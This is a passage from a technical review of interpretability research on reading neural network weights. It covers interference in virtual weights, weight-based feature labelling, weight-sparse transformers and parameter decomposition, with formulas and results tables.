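F₁ and F₂ are two fixed mixtures of channels, and A₁ and A₂ give the amount of each mixture at each position. Suppose two channels respond to fine detail and two to smooth areas, and a unit's weights on them are (0.9, 0.6, −0.3, −0.3) on the left of the patch and (−0.9, −0.6, 0.3, 0.3) on the right. If F₁ = (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) and F₂ = (0, 0, 0.3, 0.3), then A₁ is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and A₂ is −1 on the left and 1 on the right. The unit is therefore excited by fine detail on the left and smooth areas on the right, and inhibited by smooth areas on the left and fine detail on the right.

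The researchers found this pattern in six high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. Two factors, one for high and one for low frequencies, explain much of the weights from layer conv2d2 to all six. But factorising each unit separately gives every unit its own mixtures, which are hard to combine into a picture of the whole network.

### Moving the difficulty from weights to features

One objection is that these methods only move the difficulty from the weights to the features. A weight diagram is only as reliable as its labels, and an optimised image can mislead in all the ways described earlier. For example, unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars. A positive weight from it could mean that the next unit detects cars, or that the next unit detects cats and relies on other weights to cancel the response to cars. Interpreting a connection also requires correct labels at both ends.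 If 90% of labels were right and the errors were independent, both labels would be right for only 81% of connections.

Still, a labelled connection is a claim that researchers can test, as Cammarata and colleagues did by setting the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand. Researchers can also replace polysemantic neurons with clearer features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. In language models, doing so exposed another problem that even perfect labels would not solve.

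### Virtual weights and interference

In a transformer, each layer takes its input from the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position, and adds its output back to it. No single weight therefore connects two features in different layers. If the first feature adds the direction d to the stream and the second responds to the direction e, the strength of their direct connection is d·e, which is called a virtual weight. A virtual weight resembles an expanded weight, but calculating it doesn't require ignoring a ReLU, because the path through the stream is linear (apart from rescaling steps in most models).

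The stream usually has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so features share it through superposition. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If a later layer reads out each feature along its own direction, each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to its own readout and −0.5 to the other two. The −0.5 weights are interference weights, which exist only because the features share space and don't reflect anything useful that the network learned.

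Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this in a network that squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The virtual weights from the features x to the outputs x′ are U = WᵀW, a table of 100 × 100 = 10,000 numbers. Ideally, each feature would affect only its own output, so the 100 numbers on the diagonal would be 1 and the other 9,900 would be 0. But W maps the features into only 20 dimensions, so U has a rank of at most 20, which means the squares of its entries add up to at least (sum of the diagonal)²/20. If the diagonal entries are all 1, this is 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal contributes 100, leaving at least 400 for the other 9,900 entries, so their root-mean-square size must be at least √(400/9,900), or about 0.2. Training cannot remove this interference but can arrange it to do little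 harm, which is easier when each feature is active just 2% of the time, as in this model.

The note considers two definitions of interference. The first compares each virtual weight with the weight that an ideal model without the bottleneck would have. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not raise the loss, the error that training minimises. When the researchers trained a second model from a different random start, the useful weights were large in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

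In this simple model, size alone separates useful weights from interference weights fairly well. For a harder case, the researchers put 128 features into 16 dimensions and had the network imitate a more complicated function. The two kinds of weights then overlapped in size, as they also appear to do in real language models. The researchers describe all of this as preliminary.

### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights

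In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained transformer with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. To get features that were clearer than neurons, they trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but computes a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. They then multiplied out the connections between 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 transcoder features and 4,096 output scores.

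| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to output score | 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 21 million |
| Token or position to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 21 million |
| Feature to output score | 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 17 million |
| Token or position to output score, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 84 million |
| Token or position to feature, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 84 million |
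| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 ≈ 105 million |
| Total | about 331 million |

One of the model's tasks is to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the output scores is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model still predicts "E" because every path through the network gives "E" a fairly high score, while each path gives its highest score to a different wrong token.

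To sort such weights, the researchers use two measures. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists what the weight adds to each output score, p lists the predicted probabilities, and the variance weights each token by its probability. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the score of a single token j, it becomes

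½ · w² · E[s² · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never plausible. With s = 1, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.026, which is about 130 times higher.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. For a weight to a single token j, it is

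E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · (1 if j is the next token, otherwise 0)]

If w is positive, the first term is negative, and only the second can make the weight helpful. For "utions" after "IN", the second term is always zero, so the weight is harmful whenever it has an effect. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the strongest weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked these weights by effectiveness instead of size, the top ones all pointed to plausible capital letters, with "T" first and "E" second.

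A weight's size is sometimes a good guide. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text point to the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and are helpful. But the largest weights of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages point to Arabic script. Effectiveness is a better guide, though imperfect. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

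The researchers then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, so the probability of the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by about 0.07 nats. Removing 99% left roughly as many weights as the original model had parameters, and performance was much worse.

Much of the clutter is therefore easy to remove, but too many weights remain to read. Of 7,765 sampled weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would require keeping about 2.4% of all the weights, or 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers doubt that a better measure would help much and think that progress depends on finding better features. This conclusion comes from a tiny model whose transcoder still had some polysemantic features.

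### Labels computed from the weights

Virtual weights can also supply labels. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, introduced WeightLens, which labels transcoder features without a text collection or a language model to describe examples. It works through the layers in order:

1. Multiply the direction a feature responds to by every token's embedding, and keep the tokens whose values stand out far above the rest.
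2. Find earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this one, and add the tokens from their labels.
3. Run the model on each candidate token, and keep the tokens that activate the feature.

The third step is essential because the largest weight from "IN" was interference. The researchers can also list the output tokens that a feature promotes, but they have no such check for the list and warn that it may be noisy.

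WeightLens found confirmed labels for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Texts written from its labels for Gemma generally activated the features more reliably than texts written from labels based on top examples. However, the WeightLens labels left out more of what the features responded to. The method finds single tokens, so it misses features that depend on context. Labels based on examples were also poor for the features that WeightLens could not label.

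The features may also add less to the original neurons than they appear to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", but it also describes features for the word "red" that combine a few polysemantic neurons into one clear concept.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) applied virtual weights to image classifiers, using transcoders whose features can contribute to several later layers. To reduce interference, they multiplied each virtual weight by how often its two features are active together. For 50 ImageNet classes, they then fixed the ten most strongly connected features at their average activations and measured the classifier's accuracy.

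| Features chosen by | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features changed | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random choice | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Virtual weight alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Both multiplied together | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The product identified the most important features in all three networks, so the weights and the activity statistics each contain information the other lacks. But one can no longer read the connections from the weights alone. The feature labels are based on the photographs that activate each feature most, so they have the usual weaknesses of dataset examples.

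### Training with mostly zero weights

A more drastic remedy is to train a network whose weights are mostly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

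One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at either kind of opening quotation mark. A second has a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

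Another circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both changes caused the full model to make mistakes. Correctly predicting new mistakes is much stronger evidence that researchers understand a circuit than a plausible diagram of it.

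These circuits cover tasks chosen in advance, and a weight may do other things outside those tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether one short description can cover everything a weight does. They removed a weight, collected the places in the text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a small program to recognise such places. For the description to pass, restoring the weight only at those places had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25%. The description also had to apply to no more than half of the text and hold up on ten new samples.

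By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in the model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% were in a sparse model trained on simple stories. The figure was 1.5% for an ordinary model trained on the same stories and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another ordinary model. One neuron in the sparse code model seemed to detect digits, but its nine incoming weights had different roles, such as responding to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers, which a label for the neuron alone would miss. The descriptions show when a weight matters but not what it computes. Because they can refer only to nearby tokens, the percentages are probably too low.

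*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports compact circuits in a model of children's stories. In 14 of 15 additional examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the model's behaviour, with a median of 12. However, according to Turner and colleagues, a replication by Drori found that circuits in weight-sparse models can be unfaithful to what the model computes.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need far more computation, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of similar ability. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the ordinary model's prediction as expected, but they tested such changes on only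 two tasks.

### Splitting weight matrices into simple parts

Parameter decomposition keeps the trained network and looks for a better way to divide its weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

For an input x, part c contributes (v_c·x)u_c, so it responds to the direction v_c and adds the direction u_c to the output. The number of parts can exceed the number of rows and columns, which allows for superposition. But a matrix has many such decompositions, so a method needs a way to choose among them.

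In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for parts of which only a few are necessary for any given input. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, must not change the model's output much. This is a stricter test than removing them all at once. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so both count as necessary. They cannot test every combination, so they try random ones and use gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones.

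They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token position. Many had a clear role. For example, one part in an attention layer responds to the word "it", and another to punctuation and spaces. Giving the method up to four times as many parts did not increase the number it used, whereas transcoders tended to split their features further as they grew.

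With all parts active, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the necessary parts, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore misses a good deal of what the model learned later. It also held up only against a limited search for combinations of parts that damage its predictions. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent and 25.3 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but they describe the decomposition as clearly not robust at 160 steps.

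Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried to scale the idea up by pairing each part with a feature of the model's activations and learning the two together. A part is active only when its feature is. They compared their method with that of Bushnaq and colleagues on one weight matrix from each of three models. In the comparison, a language model was given four texts that activate a part and one that does not, and had to pick the odd one out, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time.

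| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts paired with features | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder, treated as a parameter decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Method of Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |

The paired parts were also better for editing. In Qwen3 8B, removing the parts most closely connected to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, compared with 0.9 times for the older method. However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination. Their parts are easier to label but have not passed the test Bushnaq and colleagues use to check that parts reflect how the network computes.

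Pairing weights with features also brings back the original objection. In GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues traced a connection from a part that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox to one that is active in news contexts more generally. They could read the connection from the weights, but they still had to name its two ends by looking at the text that activates them.
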